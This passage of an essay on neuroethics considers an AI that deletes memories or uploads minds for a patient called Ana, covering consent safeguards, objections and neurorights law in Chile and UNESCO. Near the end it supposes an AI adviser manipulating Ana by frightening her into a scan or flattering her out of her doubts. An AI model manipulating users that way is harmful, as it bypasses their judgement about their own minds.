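The examiner can't ask Ana about the deleted memory without restoring the knowledge she wanted to lose, so the AI has to settle more with her beforehand. It should first check that the request is really hers. Ienca and Andorno (2017), in *Towards new human rights in the age of neuroscience and neurotechnology*, warn that criminals could erase victims' memories to avoid identification. The man who assaulted Ana may have the most to gain from her request, so the AI should speak to her alone. It should also ask her to record her testimony before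 the deletion, in case the police reopen the investigation, and tell her that she might not recognise him if he approached her again.

The next step is to try a smaller change. Weakening the fear while leaving the knowledge might give her enough relief, and she could then judge the result with all the facts. If she still wants the whole memory gone, she can write a sealed account for her sister or a lawyer to keep, and decide what should prompt them to open it, such as a summons to testify, a medical emergency or the man's release from prison. In the meantime, whoever keeps the account could protect her without telling her why.

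The examiner can still ask about the surrounding memories and compare the answers with the baseline record, mixing these questions with others so that they don't draw attention to the gap. To check whether the AI removed enough, the examiner can watch whether the person shows fear on the street where the assault happened and listen for any mention of the assault.

Ana also has to decide whether she will know that a memory was deleted. A note that reads "You asked me to remove a memory, and your sister has the details" lets her change her mind, but she may spend years wondering what the memory was. Without a note she might have peace, but she wouldn't know there was a memory to ask for back. The AI should recommend the note and let her refuse it. It should not lie if she later asks directly whether it has ever altered her memory. She needs to hear this before she agrees, because it means the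 AI can't guarantee that she will never find out.

This choice would be less serious if deleted memories could be restored. Ienca and Andorno describe work by Nabavi and colleagues, who erased and then restored selected memories by using light to weaken and strengthen particular synapses. Nobody had yet done this in people.

### Two objections

Ana could object that this is paternalistic. It is her mind, and nobody makes her keep a baseline record before she has children or joins a monastery, either of which might change her more than the enhancement would. *On Neurorights* traces a legal version of this objection to the early 2000s, when scholars began to argue for cognitive liberty, which one of them defined as "the right and freedom to control one's own consciousness and electrochemical thought process".

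Most of the procedure withstands this objection, because Ana writes the list, chooses the stopping rules and supplies the credences. She should be able to waive steps that protect only her, such as part of the waiting period, if she understands what they are for, but not the independent examiner, because courts, her family and the next patient will rely on the examiner's findings. The comparison with parenthood also leaves out the operator, which, unlike a baby, can choose which of Ana's values to change and can profit when she says she is satisfied.

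The hardest case is a healthy Ana who understands everything, is 95 percent sure that she would survive the scan, and wants it this month. By her own figures, the scan is worth 0.8 × 0.95 × 100, or 76 years, which is more than the 40 she would give up but less than the roughly 108 that waiting is worth. The AI can show her this, and she may still refuse to wait, perhaps because she hates having a body. She has the right to reject its advice, but the AI doesn't have to operate, just as a surgeon can respect a patient's choices without agreeing to every operation she asks for.

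The opposite objection is that consent can't justify ending a person. If the scan kills Ana, her consent doesn't make it a medical treatment, and an AI with only 30 percent confidence in her survival would be doing something it thinks will probably kill her. This is a strong argument against scanning healthy people. Patients consent to operations that may kill them, but surgeons need a benefit that justifies the risk, and no surgeon would offer a healthy woman an operation with a 76 percent chance of death.

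The argument is much weaker when Ana is dying. Refusing won't save her, so the scan resembles a desperate operation more than a killing. Someone who thinks it is always wrong to deliberately shorten a life, even by a day, will still object. The AI could wait until her heart has stopped, as biostasis teams now do, though her brain would then suffer some damage.

If the upload is not Ana, its consent is missing too, because it is a new person who never agreed to exist or to take over her debts and her marriage. The examiner's finding that Ana did not survive would not justify deleting the upload. Before the scan, someone has to promise to look after the upload, whether or not it turns out to be Ana.

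### What existing rules cover

Most existing rules protect people from changes they did not choose. Ienca and Andorno's proposed right to psychological continuity would likewise protect a person's habitual thoughts, preferences and choices from "unconsented modification by third parties". By psychological continuity they mean experiencing oneself as persisting through time as the same person, not Parfit's chains of connections, so the right fits Ana's case less well than its name suggests.

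The proposed right to continuity goes further than the proposed right to mental integrity, which covers only unauthorised interference with neural signals that causes harm. Advertising that shifts people's preferences without their noticing, for example, could violate continuity without causing such harm. So the right to continuity would protect Ana if the AI removed memories she had asked it to leave alone, or made her easier to please. But it gives no guidance on a change she has asked for. A definition based on how she experiences herself would also miss a change she could not notice.

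Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to require that science and technology serve people and respect their physical and psychological integrity (Diario Oficial, 2021). Ordinary law must set the conditions for using technology on people, and must protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. It is unclear from the text whether a change that someone has chosen can violate her integrity. In *Chile’s 2021 constitutional neurorights amendment*, Zhukoff (2026) reports that the bill to implement the amendment has stalled. Zhukoff also warns that if states claim authority over their citizens' minds to keep out foreign influence, they could use that authority to control those citizens. A government could then cite the protection of Ana's mind as a reason to forbid her from changing it.

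In August 2023, the Chilean Supreme Court unanimously ordered the American company Emotiv to erase the data it had collected from Guido Girardi, a former senator, as Spichak (2025) reports in *The Controversial Push for New Brain and Neurorights*. Girardi had bought an Emotiv headset that records the brain's electrical activity. Cornejo-Plaza, Cippitani and Pasquino (2024) explain in *Chilean Supreme Court ruling on the protection of brain activity* that he objected to how the company stored his data, and that it kept users' data for research even after they closed their accounts. Emotiv replied that he had accepted its terms and that the research data were anonymous.

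The headset did not alter Girardi's brain, so the ruling does not address who survives an alteration. It does matter for the baseline record, which would contain far more intimate data than Girardi's. Ana should agree separately to each use of it. She should also decide in advance what happens if the enhanced Ana demands its erasure, because the examiner would then have nothing to compare her with. Lawyers still dispute whether minds need new rights. *Neurorights*, a comparison of legal reforms, cites critics who think that existing rights to privacy, mental integrity and data protection could protect some of the same interests.

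In November 2025, UNESCO's 194 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. Inside Privacy's *UNESCO adopts first global framework on neurotechnology ethics* reports that it is not legally binding, but addresses companies and research organisations as well as governments. According to a summary from three of the national commissions for UNESCO, the recommendation emphasises free and informed decisions, prohibits coercion and opposes non-therapeutic enhancement for healthy children. It also calls on governments to ensure that their rules on enhancement don't worsen inequality, lead to discrimination or compromise human dignity. The summary contains no test for whether an enhanced person is still the same person, and does not mention uploading. It does say that workers should be able to opt out of workplace neurotechnology at any time, which would be impossible after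 a destructive scan.

OpenAI publishes rules for its AI models in a document called the Model Spec. Its article *Sharing the latest Model Spec* describes balancing users' autonomy with precautions against harm, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* lists respect for user freedom among the things the Spec defines. Those are reasonable aims, but a model can't weigh Ana's freedom against harm until someone has decided whether the scan would harm her, and that depends on which criterion is used.

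Anthropic has published a constitution for its Claude models. *Claude's new constitution* explains that the document plays a crucial part in training and directly shapes how Claude behaves. But Anthropic wrote it for general-access models and notes that some models with specialised uses don't fully fit it. An AI that edits brains would probably be one of those, so the assistant that advises Ana could be working under different rules from the system that operates on her.

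Both companies also tell their models not to manipulate users. That rule is easiest to apply to an adviser, which could break it by frightening Ana into the scan or flattering her out of her doubts. It is harder to apply to an operator, because manipulation usually means influencing someone in a way that bypasses her judgement, and editing Ana's brain does that even when she has asked for it. A rule for operators would have to distinguish the changes she authorised from the rest, most naturally by using her written list.
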